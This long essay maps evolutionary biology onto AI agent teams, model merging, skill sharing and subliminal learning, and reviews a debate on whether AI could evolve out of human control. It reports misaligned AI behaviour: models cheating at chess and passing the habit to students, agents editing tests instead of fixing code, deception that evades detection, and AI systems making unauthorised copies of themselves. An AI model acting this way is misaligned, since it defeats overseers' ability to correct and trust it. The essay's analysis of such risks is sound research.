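If a company updates every family's inherited AI system at once, it removes much of the difference between families, just as heavy migration makes groups of cells more alike. Rainey (2023) doubts that the inherited information could ever be free of outside influence. Inheriting devices is also difficult because a human generation lasts about 25 years, far longer than most software remains in use.

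Businesses vary and compete, but as Rainey (2026) points out, they don't ordinarily leave offspring. They could reproduce much faster if AI systems stored a firm's routines, knowledge and training methods in a form that the firm could copy to a new site. Schönfeldt develops this idea in *A Major Evolutionary Transition in Individuality through Replicating Augmented Collective Intelligence Organisations*. Firms seldom replicate today because training people and transferring an organisation's structure takes so many resources. AI agents could copy themselves and much of the structure, and the new firm could then hire people where it needed them. Schönfeldt calls the results preliminary, and the argument is theoretical.

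Opening branches creates lineages of firms only if successful branches open others or head office copies new branches from the most successful existing ones. If head office sets up every branch from the same manual, a successful branch leaves no more offspring than a poor one. Having head office copy the most successful branches resembles the EvoMAS pool.

Each new branch of such a firm would copy its parent's software but recruit its people from the general population, so its staff would resemble the parent's only through hiring and training. Rainey thinks these firms would probably choose, train and keep people according to how well they followed the AI systems' routines.

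## What happens when AI agents share learned components

A new team can inherit skills from a parent team, but agents can also pick up skills from other agents while they work, much as bacteria pick up genes. In Smith and colleagues' simulation, gene transfer can also remove a function, because the gap where a neighbour lacks a gene can overwrite a working copy.

AI agents share learned components in at least four ways, and only some of them involve a loss like this.

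| Way of sharing | What happens to the receiving agent | Effect on functions |
|---|---|---|
| Copying a skill file or tool | It keeps its own files and gets another | Adds one, if the agent can use it |
| Averaging weights | Each parent's training counts for only part of the result | Dilutes them, and damages those on which the parents conflict |
| Routing tasks to intact specialists | Nothing | Adds functions to the team but not to any agent |
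| Training on another model's output | Its weights shift towards the other model's behaviour | Adds weaker versions of some and can dilute or replace others |

### Copying skill files

Suppose half the agents in a large team have skills one to five and the other half have six to ten. If each agent copies every file it lacks, all of them have all ten skills after one round. Under the simulation's shuffling rule, only about one in 1,024 would. Copying files is therefore much faster than gene transfer at producing agents that could each found a team alone. To imitate the simulation, an agent would have to synchronise its folder with a teammate's and delete any file the teammate lacked.

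In *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control*, Banu (2026) likens loading tools at run time to horizontal gene transfer. Banu's design includes a "Plasmid Registry", a store that checks whether an agent is allowed to have a tool before supplying it. Banu uses the comparison to guide the software's design, not to test how agents evolve.

An agent may be unable to use a skill file it receives, just as a cell may be unable to use a gene from another cell. Lan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Skill Transfer*, found that the same skill file could greatly improve a strong model's results while a weak model gained little and sometimes did worse than with no file. The strong model carried out checks that the instructions had left out, while the weak one skipped them. When the researchers rewrote the files to spell out such steps, both weak and strong agents passed more tasks. *Skill is Not One-Size-Fits-All*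 (2026) cites a finding that on 87% of tasks, at least one of several models given the same skill file gained nothing from it.

Strong agents may also gain little if they can already do the job. In *Counterfactual Trace Auditing of LLM Agent Skills*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared Claude Sonnet 4.5's work on 49 software tasks with and without a skill file for each. The files raised the average pass rate by only 0.3 percentage points and nearly doubled the amount of text the model processed. The pass rate was already at least 90% on 37 tasks, which left little room for improvement. It rose by 3.6 points on the ten tasks of medium difficulty. It fell on only one task, where the skill led the agent to finish too soon. Copying a skill file to an agent can therefore suppress something the agent used to do, even though it deletes nothing.

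Carrying many skills can also lower performance. *SkillsBench* (2026) reports gains of 18 to 19 points on tasks that came with one to three skills, but only 10 points on tasks with four or more. These were different tasks, so the number of skills may not explain the gap. *Skill-Use* (2026) tested the effect more directly by mixing the right skill with irrelevant ones. Going from one skill to 10 lowered performance, mainly because agents often used no skill at all. Going from 10 to 30 made little difference.

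Similarity between skills causes more selection errors than the number of skills does. In *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail* (2026), agents always chose the right skill from a library of 20 distinct ones, but adding a similar skill for each one cut their accuracy by 7 to 30%.

In Smith and colleagues' model, a cell has no disadvantage from carrying every function, and each function is either present or absent. But according to *What Does a Skill Actually Do?* (2026), the effect of a skill library is not the sum of the effects of its individual skills, and *SkillsInjector* (2026) reports that most skills help but a long tail of them lowers the pass rate. An agent with every skill file could therefore do worse than a specialist with one, which would favour keeping skills spread across the team.

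### Sharing experience between lineages

Agents can share records of their work and build their own versions of each other's improvements, as pairs of agents do in Weng and colleagues' Group-Evolving Agents. An agent can add something its partner discovered and keep its own features.

The best agent from the sharing method scored 88.3% on Polyglot, compared with 68.3% for agents whose lineages evolved in isolation. Weng and colleagues traced nine tools that had improved the agents on SWE-bench Verified. The best agent from the sharing method had eight of them, and the best from the isolated lineages had five. The isolated lineages had also discovered the other four, but in branches that didn't lead to their best agent.

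Organisms that reproduce without sex also have this problem. Two useful mutations that arise in different lineages can't be combined in one descendant, so one lineage usually displaces the other, and the displaced lineage's mutation is lost. Recombination can bring the mutations together, an advantage called the Fisher–Muller effect. The best agent from the sharing method drew on 17 earlier agents, compared with nine for the best isolated agent.

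Sharing also helped agents repair damaged code. The researchers put a bug into an agent's code and paired it with a working agent. Over five trials, the pairs fixed the bug in 1.4 rounds on average, while damaged agents evolving alone took five rounds. A cell that regains a lost gene from a neighbour benefits in the same way.

The isolated lineages followed the design of the Darwin Gödel Machine, which also chooses parents by a different rule. That rule could explain some of the difference in scores, although the tools confined to separate branches suggest that sharing mattered.

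### Merging specialists

Gilestro (2026), in *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence*, tested what happens when models combine their weights. Each specialist was a fixed base model plus an adapter trained on one kind of task: list puzzles, string puzzles or arithmetic. If W₀ is the base model's weights and D₁, D₂ and D₃ are the changes that the three adapters make to them, averaging the adapters gives:

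W = W₀ + (D₁ + D₂ + D₃)/3

Each specialist's training counts at a third of its original strength. Some skills survive this dilution and others don't.

On fairly easy tasks, merged models beat the best of the specialist models they were made from. With a base model of 0.5 billion parameters, they answered 65% of questions correctly, compared with 59% for the best specialist. With 7 billion parameters, the scores were 87% and 81%. Only the merged models were competent at all three kinds of task. In the smaller model, dropping conflicting changes before combining the rest was more reliable than plain averaging, which beat the best specialist in four of five runs.

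On harder tasks at 7 billion parameters, averaging scored 41%, no better than the best specialist. Routing, which leaves the specialists intact and sends each question to the one trained for it, scored 50%. Gilestro found a wider gap with an unrelated base model of 1.7 billion parameters, where averaging scored 17% and routing scored 33%.

Gilestro attributes the difference to how much each kind of task depended on the adapters. The 7-billion-parameter base model could do much of the easy work without an adapter, so diluting the adapters did little harm. On hard tasks, most of the ability was in the adapters, so diluting them did more harm.

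To reproduce, a routed team must copy every specialist, so it resembles a scattered community in Smith and colleagues' simulation. A merged model has at least part of each skill, so it is closer to a complete cell that could found a community alone. On the hard tasks, selection for the highest score would favour routing and so keep the skills scattered.

Merging models is common. Minut, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) report in *Mergenetic* that about 30% of the models on one public leaderboard were merges at the time. Their software uses evolutionary algorithms to choose how much weight each parent gets. In one case, it merged models specialised in Italian, English, German and Dutch, and the result beat all four, with accuracy gains of up to 19% on a science benchmark. The parent models stay fixed during the search, so selection acts on how they are combined.

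### Conflicting conventions

Two specialists may have learned to answer the same kind of question in different ways. For a two-way choice, one might answer "yes" or "no" and the other "1" or "2". Each is correct according to its own training, but no merged model can follow both conventions. Gilestro compares such conventions to two versions of a gene that compete for the same place on a chromosome. An unrelated skill is more like a gene at a new place, which doesn't have to displace anything.

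Gilestro measured the damage by training pairs of image classifiers on the same pictures but changing the labels of some classes for one of them. As the share of relabelled classes rose, the merged model's accuracy fell from 97% to 3%. In a test with language models, two specialists learned opposite ways to respond to "sort this list" when the instruction didn't state a direction. With full conflict, their merged model scored between 2% and 16% on these questions in three runs, while the specialists scored 23 to 25%.

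Specialist models that had simply learned different things merged well. When Gilestro trained language models on separate tasks for 12 passes through the data instead of one, their merged model's accuracy on those tasks rose from 76% to 95%. The distance between two models' weights therefore predicted poorly whether they would merge well. Counting how often the two models disagreed on the same questions before merging was more useful. Across 39 pairs, this count had a rank correlation of 0.45 with the accuracy lost in merging, so it gives only a rough forecast of the loss.

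### Six generations of merging

Gilestro also followed three lineages of a 1.5-billion-parameter model for six generations. Each generation started with its parent's adapter and trained it on a new skill, using 300 new examples and 150 from earlier skills. All three lineages learned the same six skills in different orders, so each had skills the others lacked early on but not by the end. Gilestro tested several policies for merging and ran each one three times.

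| Policy | Final accuracy over the six skills |
|---|---|
| Never merge | 0.80 |
| Merge only if the result beats the unmerged model | 0.79 |
| Merge through generation 2, then stop | 0.79 |
| Merge every generation with an ancestor from three generations earlier | 0.66 |
| Merge every generation with another lineage | 0.27 |

Merging at first helped lineages that could decline a merge, which led those that never merged by 0.68 to 0.60, but the advantage soon disappeared. Lineages forced to merge with one another did about as well as the others for three generations, then fell from 0.65 to 0.27.

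Merging with an ancestor did less harm, probably because the ancestor shared all the lineage's conventions and lacked only its newest skills. This was still worse than not merging, perhaps because averaging a model with an older version of itself dilutes what it has learned since.

Conflicting conventions didn't determine when accuracy collapsed, even though the collapse began around the time partners started to bring them. Gilestro tested their role by moving the two conflicting skills to the first two generations or the last two. With the late schedule, accuracy collapsed from generation 4, before the lineages had learned the conflicting pair. With the early schedule, it dipped when the pair arrived, recovered by generation 3 and collapsed from generation 5. The conflicts can still make each merge more harmful. The timing of the collapse may depend on how long an adapter has been training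 or how many skills it holds, but the experiment can't separate these because both rose together on every schedule.

In the main runs, no lineage died out or replaced another. The lineages had variation and inheritance but no differential reproduction, so they failed one of Lewontin's three conditions. In a further run, Gilestro added selection by replacing the worst lineage with a copy of the best after each generation. Accuracy rose faster early on but ended at about the same level.

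The training schedule limited the benefit of merging, because every lineage eventually learned every skill by itself. But Smith and colleagues' cells can't regain a lost function without transfer. Merging might therefore help agents for longer if they can't train on the skills they lack.

### Training on another model's output

Training on a mixture of several models' outputs also dilutes rare skills. Suppose only one of four models has a certain skill, which appears in one of every 1,000 of its outputs, and a new model trains on 100 outputs. If all 100 come from one of the four models, chosen at random, there is a 2.4% chance that at least one shows the skill. If they come equally from all four, the chance is 2.5%. Mixing guarantees that the skilled model is included, up from a one-in-four chance, but only a quarter of the outputs then come from it. Gilestro proves that these two effects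 cancel for any sufficiently rare skill. Taking all 100 outputs from the skilled model would raise the chance to 9.5%, but that requires knowing which model has the skill.

Repeatedly training models on their predecessors' output can reduce the variety of what they produce. Gilestro trained an image generator on handwritten digits, then trained each new generator on its predecessor's drawings. After 15 generations, the number of kinds of digit had fallen from 30 to one. Replacing about 10% of the training data with real digits preserved all 30 kinds.

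A model can also pass on traits to another model through outputs that have no apparent connection to those traits. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues called this effect subliminal learning. They gave a teacher model a preference for a particular animal and had it write sequences of numbers. A student model trained only on these numbers often acquired the preference. The effect appeared when teacher and student shared a base model but not, for example, when GPT-4.1 taught a Qwen model.

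Mathematically, a common starting point should help. If the student and teacher models start with the same weights, a small training step that brings the student's outputs closer to the teacher's also tends to move the student's weights in the direction the teacher's weights moved. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) adds that the two models need similar internal structures to connect the same patterns of numbers with the same trait.

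Later work found that a common starting point is not strictly necessary. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) trained many students from Pythia, a family of small language models, and compared them with control students whose teachers had no added preference.

| Teacher and student | Students with a stronger preference than every control | Median rise among those students |
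|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same initial weights, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different initial weights, same order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 points |

The traits passed between unrelated models, but usually weakly. In a second method, the student wrote the text itself and learned the teacher's probabilities for each next word. With this method, sharing a base model did not consistently strengthen the transfer.

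Other quantitative tests mostly support a strong but imperfect barrier to transfer between model families. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), a Qwen teacher led a Qwen student to name cats in 57 to 80% of its answers, but led a Llama student to do so in only a few percent. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer between Qwen and OLMo models in either direction.

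The effect can be fragile even within one family. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that it depended on the adapter's size and usually weakened or vanished when the test prompt differed from the training prompt. It disappeared when they trained all the student's weights instead of an adapter, although Tang and colleagues got transfer that way in Pythia.

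This route can also pass on skills. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a teacher model to count letters, then trained a student from the same base model on the teacher's answers to unrelated questions. The student's counting accuracy rose from 27.3% to 59.8%, compared with 95.2% for the teacher. A control student trained on the base model's answers didn't improve.

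Students also picked up unwanted behaviour. One teacher cheated at computer chess, and students trained on its number sequences tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the untrained model.

Traits that pass mainly between models with the same base resemble plasmids that pass mainly between members of one bacterial clone. But this boundary depends on the base model, not the team, so rival teams that use the same base are kin in this sense, while a team that mixes base models has barriers to transfer within it. Averaging adapters has a similar limit because each adapter fits a particular base model, but skill files can pass between any teams.

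### Private and public libraries

Whether file sharing helps a team become a unit of selection depends on who can read the files. In an invented example, a job requires ten skills. Team A has discovered all ten and team B eight. Each agent starts with only one skill file. If there is a library, each agent copies every file in it.

| | No library | A private library for each team | One public library |
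|---|---|---|---|
| Skills in team A | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Skills in team B | 8 | 8 | 10 |
| Agents in A that could found a complete team alone | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Agents in B that could do so | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Can selection favour A because of its skills? | Yes | Yes | No |

Like transfer in Smith and colleagues' simulation, a team's private library brings scattered functions together in single members and leaves the teams different from one another. If team A does better work and a breeder makes more copies of it, the new teams inherit the skills that made A successful.

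With a public library, team B catches up at once. This is better if the only goal is for both teams to do the job, but it removes selection between the teams on these skills. When every team has the same skills, the covariance between skills and number of offspring in the Price equation is zero. A harmful file, such as one that teaches cheating, can also reach every team, leaving no unaffected team to replace the affected ones.

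Teams that use a public library may still differ in their prompts, adapters or the connections between agents, and selection between teams can act on those differences. If teams with separate libraries kept importing files, their libraries would become more alike, much as migration makes groups of cells more alike in Wright's island formula.

Existing systems fall at different points between the two extremes. The files in Cao and colleagues' experiment were private to one succession of teams, while the lessons stored in Hu and colleagues' EvoMAS are public. Weng and colleagues' system shares experience within pairs, but the pairs change, so an improvement can eventually reach almost any lineage. Their results are therefore evidence for sharing across lineages rather than within a closed group.

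None of these studies tests Smith and colleagues' claim that transfer lowers the barrier to founding a group from few members, because none lets the number of founders evolve. Weng and colleagues fixed the group size at two. The policy in Gilestro's experiment that let lineages decline a merge comes closest to letting the number of founders evolve. Lineages declined 44% of merges in the first generation and all of them in the sixth, but a test score decided each merge separately, and no lineage inherited a preference for having one parent or two.

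A direct test would give each agent an inherited preference for how many agents should found the next team. Each team's skills would start out spread among its members, and only some runs would allow private copying. If founders carried their files with them, private copying should remove the barrier to founding a team with a single agent. In a team that had all the skills between its members, one round of copying would give every agent the full set, so any one of them could found the next team alone.

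## Germline restriction and who controls copying

If every agent in a team has all the team's skills, any of them can found the next team and pass on any other changes it has acquired. A liver cell also has all the genes needed to build a person, but it is not part of the germline, so it never gives rise to one, and any change in it is lost when the body dies.

The worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* separates its germline after only four cell divisions. If researchers remove the germline cells, the worm develops normally but can't make eggs or sperm (Howe, Cornwallis and Griffin, 2024, *Conflict-reducing innovations in development enable increased multicellular complexity*).

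A germline that separates early and then rests passes on fewer mutations, because its cells divide less and copying errors arise during division. If each division had a 1% chance of breaking a given gene, an egg formed after ten divisions would have a working copy 90% of the time, compared with 67% for an egg formed after 40.

Separating the germline early also stops competition among the body's cells from affecting the offspring. Suppose a mutation arises in one of 1,000 cells and makes it divide 20% faster. After the other cells have divided ten more times, the mutant's share has grown from 0.1% to 0.4%. If the body then makes eggs from randomly chosen cells, 0.4% of those cells carry the mutation. If the germline had already separated and the mutation arose outside it, no eggs would carry the mutation, however fast the mutant cells multiplied. Without early separation, cell lineages can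 compete to produce the offspring, as in some sea squirts. When two colonies fuse, certain lineages produce only germ cells and contribute nothing to the rest of the shared body.

### Early and late germlines

Many organisms do not set aside a germline early in development. The freshwater animal *Hydra* has stem cells throughout its adult body that can produce either ordinary tissue or germ cells. Plants also make germ cells throughout adult life, and they tend to have a higher mutation rate per generation.

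Howe and colleagues compared 129 lineages of plants, animals, fungi and algae to test whether those with an early germline have larger or more complex bodies. They counted a germline as early if it separates before the organism reproduces and no adult stem cell contributes to both the germline and the rest of the body. Only five groups in their data had an early germline: vertebrates and their closest relatives, molluscs, segmented worms, the group that includes insects and nematodes, and some volvocine algae.

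The researchers also recorded whether each organism has a strict bottleneck, meaning it never reproduces by budding or splitting. The last column of the table gives a Bayesian counterpart of a p-value, and they treated values below 0.05 as significant.

| Comparison | Finding | pMCMC |
|---|---|---|
| Early germline and number of cell types, adjusted for number of cells | More types | 0.012 |
| The same, animals only | More types | 0.018 |
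| The same, without animals | No clear relationship | 0.669 |
| Early germline and number of cells | No clear relationship | 0.933 |
| Strict bottleneck and number of cell types, adjusted for number of cells | No clear relationship | 0.573 |
| Strict bottleneck and number of cells | No clear relationship | 0.197 |

In the first result, organisms with a late germline had 10% to 57% fewer cell types (95% interval) than organisms of the same size with an early one. Without the adjustment for number of cells, the relationship was weaker and no longer significant.

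The bottleneck results seem to conflict with Ryan's finding that only lineages with a single-cell stage have complex bodies. But Howe and colleagues classed any species that sometimes reproduces by splitting as lacking a strict bottleneck, and an occasional single-cell stage may be enough to limit conflict. Strict bottlenecks and early germlines were also correlated (0.74), so a bottleneck might contribute to complexity indirectly, by making an early germline more likely to evolve.

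The evidence that germlines made complex bodies possible is weak. In this dataset, the early germline seems to have evolved only once in animals, so some other feature unique to animals could explain their many cell types. The volvocine algae also evolved an early germline but did not become similarly complex. Even if the germline was the cause, it may not have worked by suppressing conflict. Cells that must stay able to produce eggs or sperm may be less free to specialise, and an early germline would free most of the body from that requirement.

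An oak tree has no early germline but is still a reproducing individual, so lacking one doesn't prevent a team of AI agents from being a unit of selection.

### Cheats as the first germline

The explanation that the germline originated because groups with one left more offspring groups is circular, since it assumes that groups could already reproduce. *Cheats as first propagules* (Rainey and Kerr, 2010) proposes a way around this problem, based on the *Pseudomonas* mats that Hammerschmidt and colleagues later bred in the laboratory.

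The cheats that stop making glue and speed up a mat's collapse are also the cells best able to leave it, because they swim well and nothing holds them in place. If one of them reaches a new site and another mutation restores its ability to make glue, it can found a new mat. The mat then reproduces through its cheats, which act as a germline, while the glue-making cells act as the body that dies.

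Rainey and Kerr argue that selection can improve a life cycle that depends on chance mutations, because the rate of switching between the two types is heritable. In their model, a high rate is best when vacant sites are common, because mats that make cheats quickly also start new mats quickly. When sites are rare, a lower rate is better because the mat lasts longer and releases more cheats in total. They also cite an experiment that forced bacteria to alternate between two forms. After four cycles, two of 12 lines had evolved the ability to switch at random without a new mutation each time.

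In another possible version, the cheats are the original germline and produce helper cells by mutation. The helpers build the mat and die with it. This version needs mutation in only one direction, but self-sacrificing cells must arise among cells that exploit them.

Hammerschmidt and colleagues' experiment showed that mats can evolve when they reproduce through cheats, but not that any animal's germline began this way. The proposal also depends on the mat being unable to copy itself. An operator can copy a team of AI agents while it runs, so no agent has to leave to start a new one. The nearest counterpart to a cheat might be an agent that neglects the team's task to write notes about its own methods. If the next team starts from those notes, that agent would shape it more than the agents that did the work.

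### Agents that pass on what they learn

A blacksmith's children don't inherit the strong arms their parent developed at the forge, because exercise doesn't change the genes in eggs and sperm. AI agents have no such barrier. An agent can save a lesson to memory or a skill file, and a developer can train the lesson into the weights. Researchers who study evolvable AI say in a statement from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research that such systems could inherit acquired traits and improve by design instead of relying on useful random mutations.

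This makes improvement faster but lets damage accumulate. Suppose a new team replaces the old one after each job. On each job, there is a 10% chance that an agent picks up a harmful habit, such as editing a test instead of fixing the code, and a 10% chance that an agent makes a useful discovery. The table shows what the 21st team starts with.

| What each team inherits | Chance of at least one harmful habit | Chance of at least one useful discovery |
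|---|---|---|
| Only the original design | 0% | 0% |
| Everything earlier agents learned | 88% | 88% |
| Whatever passes a test that blocks 90% of harmful habits and no discoveries | 18% | 88% |

The first row resembles an animal with an early germline, apart from the mutations that arise in the germline. The last row has no close counterpart in animals, because they can't inspect what their body cells have acquired and send the useful parts to their eggs. The 18% would be higher if harmful habits were hard to detect.

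Lewontin's conditions allow this kind of inheritance, so a team with it can still be a unit of selection. But a memory entry that agents tend to copy into their notes can persist even if it makes the team slightly worse.

### Master weights as an imposed germline

Suppose instead that a developer keeps a model's master weights on its own computers and runs thousands of copies for customers. Each copy learns something about its job, and the developer deletes what the copy learned when the job ends. The next version of the model starts from the master weights. The master weights then resemble a germline, and the running copies resemble the rest of the body.

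The resemblance is only partial because the master weights don't belong to any one team. A worm with better genes leaves more worms that carry those genes. If one team of agents outperforms another that runs on the same model, both receive the same next version. Since the weights don't pass on any difference between the teams, selection between teams can't act on them. If these weights are a germline, they are the germline of the developer's line of models.

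The experience of deployed copies can also affect the master weights if the developer trains the next version on records of what those copies did, even though nobody copies their memories directly. User ratings can have a similar effect. The separation between deployed copies and master weights depends on what the developer discards, and the developer can change that policy at any time.

The worm's germline evolved because of its effects on worms and their ancestors, and each worm's development recreates it without outside enforcement. A developer might guard the team's weights to protect its business or prevent misuse, but nothing in the team maintains that restriction. If the developer publishes the weights, anyone with enough computing power can retrain them and start a new lineage.

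### Ecological scaffolding

Living groups may also have started with a life cycle that came from their environment, as when reeds in a pond act as scaffolds for films of bacteria. In the model from *Ecological scaffolding and the evolution of individuality* (Black, Bourrat and Rainey, 2020), the environment has to supply only separate patches of food and some way for cells to travel between them.

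One cell founds each patch. Its descendants multiply, use up the food and begin to die. After a fixed time, the model picks cells at random from all the survivors, and each of them founds a new patch.

The time before dispersal determines which cells do well. In an invented example, a patch of fast-growing cells has 1,000 living cells on day 10 but only 50 on day 30, because the food has run out. A patch of slow-growing cells has 400 on day 10 and 300 on day 30. A founder picked at random from the living cells has a 71% chance of being a fast grower on day 10, but only a 14% chance on day 30. Fast growers would still outcompete slow growers within any patch that contained both, but patches full of fast growers leave few founders if dispersal comes late.

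Black and colleagues ran the model 50 times for 200 generations of patches under each of two dispersal schedules. A patch with the starting growth rate reached its peak size at time 16.5. With dispersal at time 10, cells evolved to grow as fast as the model allowed. With dispersal at time 30, they evolved to grow more slowly, and patches had more living cells at dispersal. As with Hammerschmidt and colleagues' mats, the groups' fitness seems to rise at the expense of their cells' fitness, but only because the researchers measured cell fitness over a shorter period.

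They then let cells produce a second type that eats but can't reproduce or travel, a rough stand-in for the non-reproductive cells of a body. When these cells did nothing useful, evolution eliminated them. When they helped the other type disperse, selection favoured them if dispersal came late, and the chance of producing one at each division settled at about 8%. Selection did not favour them if dispersal came early, because under the model's limit on growth, any cell that slowed reproduction was too great a disadvantage. A division between germline and body can therefore begin to evolve while the environment still controls reproduction, provided the cycle is long enough that success depends on more than fast reproduction.

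The patches are not organisms, however. Black and colleagues point out that they would immediately lose their ability to evolve as units if the separate patches and the means of dispersal disappeared. A transition requires the groups of cells to take over separation and dispersal themselves, for example by evolving a reliable switch between cells that stay and cells that leave. The model also assumes that one cell founds each patch, that all dispersal happens at once and that no cells migrate between patches at other times.

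*Scaffolding individuality* calls a group "Darwinian-like" if outside conditions give it heritable differences in fitness, and fully Darwinian if it also has internal mechanisms that police its members and mark its boundary. By this standard, the team designs in Hu and colleagues' EvoMAS are only Darwinian-like, since they would no longer reproduce if the program that copies them stopped.

The model also gives breeders a reason to consider when they score teams. A team that writes code quickly but leaves it hard to change might score well after a day and badly after a month. Scoring after a day could favour such teams for the same reason that early dispersal favours fast growers. No experiment described here has tested this in AI agents.

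The outside conditions can include other living things. *Individuality Through Ecology* argues that when unrelated partners combine, one partner can serve as the scaffold for another. People already do something like this for AI by running the computers, choosing which systems to copy and deleting the rest. A dispute over what would happen if AI systems took over some of that work began before 2026 and became sharper that year.

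### Domesticated or feral

The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argued in 2023 that competition between companies already subjects AI to natural selection, which will tend to produce selfish systems. In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich reply that meeting Lewontin's conditions isn't enough to support this conclusion. Following Godfrey-Smith, they argue that evolution can be more or less Darwinian. AI differs from the clearest biological cases because engineers direct the changes and can redesign a system in one large step. Engineers can also share improvements across lineages, which weakens selection between lineages.

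Boudry and Friederich compare AI to domesticated animals. Dogs vary and reproduce at different rates, but breeders have selected many of them for being gentle with people. According to Human Progress' *Will Humanity Be Subjugated by Superintelligent AIs?*, domestication in biology means that humans control an animal's reproduction, so house cats are only partly domesticated. Boudry and Friederich do agree with Hendrycks that highly capable AI systems could be very dangerous if they "went feral" and reproduced without human supervision.

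Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry give a less reassuring account in *Evolvable AI* (PNAS, 2026). According to The Living Library, they distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment and control erodes. They warn that ecosystem scenarios have reliably produced cheating, parasitism and deception, even in very simple digital organisms. Their proposals include controlling which AI systems can be copied and treating model variants as genetic material.

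Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, accepts the distinction but disagrees about where current systems fall.

| Case | Müller and colleagues | Boudry |
|---|---|---|
| The Darwin Gödel Machine | It moves closer to an ecosystem | People chose its benchmarks, so it is domesticated |
| Public weights that many people copy and modify | This is more like ecology than animal breeding | There are many breeders, as there were for dogs and crops |
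| Systems that users select for engagement or attacks | Later selection can bring back selfish traits | People with bad aims are still doing the selecting |
| AI that reproduces without supervision | Prevent it by controlling replication | Ban its release, though an arms race is likelier than catastrophe |

Boudry has the better case on the Darwin Gödel Machine, because its agents can't rewrite the rules for choosing parents. The dispute over public weights is harder to settle because Boudry focuses on whether people are doing the selecting, while Müller and colleagues focus on whether anyone can control the overall result. Thousands of people could each choose a model for good reasons and still spread a trait that none of them wanted or noticed.

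Müller and colleagues also argue that animal breeding is a poor guide to AI because breeders select for traits such as milk or fur, which don't affect whether people can control the animal. Developers select AI for cognitive ability, which might affect control. Boudry answers that decades of selecting chess programs for strength have not made them harder to control. But chess programs can only choose moves on a board, so they are weak evidence about agents that can write and run code.

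### What selection can see

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) respond to Boudry's shorter commentary in PNAS, *Domesticated, not feral*, in *Reply to Boudry*. They argue that even controlled breeding can go wrong, because breeders of complex AI will have to judge systems by their behaviour and may miss rare catastrophic failures. If a system fails disastrously once in 100,000 uses, 10,000 test runs have only about a 10% chance of revealing the problem, while a million uses would produce about ten failures.

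In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry agrees that this carries some risk but replies that breeders have always worked this way. People bred dogs for thousands of years without knowing anything about genes. The comparison shows that breeding by appearance can work, though a badly bred dog can do far less damage than a widely used AI system.

They also disagree about deception. Müller and colleagues argue that it could give AI systems leverage over people, which might help the systems gain the ability to replicate. Boudry objects that deceptive wing markings help a moth leave more offspring, while a deployed language model gains no descendants by misleading someone. But in the earlier essay, Boudry also argues that developers retrain models that deceive, which selects against deception. These two claims are consistent only if the first is about deployed copies and the second is about successive versions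 of the model. A deployed copy, like a body cell, may leave no descendants and still affect which version the developer builds next through its behaviour.

Developers choosing among versions can select only on what they detect. Suppose that out of 100 candidate versions, 80 are honest, ten deceive clumsily and ten deceive only when nobody can tell. A developer that rejects every version it catches will keep 90, and the deceptive share will fall from 20% to about 11%. This supports Boudry's view that selection makes models better behaved overall. But all the deceptive versions that remain are undetectable, which also supports Müller and colleagues' comparison with antibiotics, in which imperfect control favours whatever evades it.

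Müller and colleagues discuss how soon AI could escape human control, citing experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit prompting and others in which they made unauthorised copies by exploiting weaknesses in host computers. They acknowledge that this ability did not evolve but say it could allow uncontrolled evolution to begin. That would also require the copies to differ in heritable ways that affect how many further copies they make. An agent that runs on a company's remote model might be able to copy its own code and memory but not the model's weights, in which case the company could still cut off its descendants' access to the model.

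Müller and colleagues invoke the precautionary principle, under which a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to delay cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible harm. Boudry responds that precaution can cause harm too, and cites the deaths from fossil-fuel pollution that followed opposition to nuclear power. But Boudry supports banning the release of self-replicating agents, so in practice they disagree mostly about how urgent the danger is and how much else to regulate.

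Requiring approval for replication would impose something like a germline from outside, since only approved systems could have descendants. The HUN-REN statement calls for human control over AI reproduction to be centralised, absolute and complete. Such control would be difficult for weights that are already public, and harder for prompts and skill files, which are ordinary text. Regulators would also have to decide which systems need such controls. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, argue that the line between breeder and ecosystem scenarios will be hard to enforce without measurable thresholds, and that assessments should cover both the model and the whole system around it.

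## Conflict between parts when the parts are copies

Requiring approval before an AI system can replicate would resemble the limits on cell division in a healthy body. In skin, for example, new cells form about as fast as old ones die. If a mutation lets one cell and all its descendants keep dividing without dying, there will be about a million of them after 20 rounds of division. They multiply at the expense of the body, as happens in cancer.

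*Cancer across the tree of life* (Aktipis, Boddy and colleagues, 2015) describes cancer as cheating on the cooperation between cells. Healthy cells limit their own division, die when the body no longer needs them, do specialised jobs, share resources and maintain the material around them. Cancer cells break some of these rules and so multiply faster. Across more than 9,000 animal post-mortems, 2.8% of the mammals, 2.2% of the reptiles and 1.9% of the birds had cancer. Whales and elephants have less cancer than their number of cells would suggest.

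A body that grew from one cell can still contain this conflict because relatedness matters only at the gene that causes the behaviour. A new mutation is absent from the rest of the body, so relatedness at that gene is zero even if the cells match everywhere else. In their 2022 review, Howe and colleagues call cancer cells "short-sighted" cheats because nearly all die with the body. A few cancers of dogs, Tasmanian devils and clams can spread between animals, and these have had time to evolve ways around their hosts' defences.

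### Conflict in the first bodies

Biologists disagree about how much such conflict mattered when bodies first evolved. Jacobus Boomsma argued in a 2022 book that it mattered very little. In a clump of identical cells, Hamilton's rule requires helping to be only slightly more efficient than acting alone, and the cells have nothing to fight over. Boomsma adds that later conflicts are mostly about how a mature body divides its resources, such as between male and female functions, and so don't threaten the body itself.

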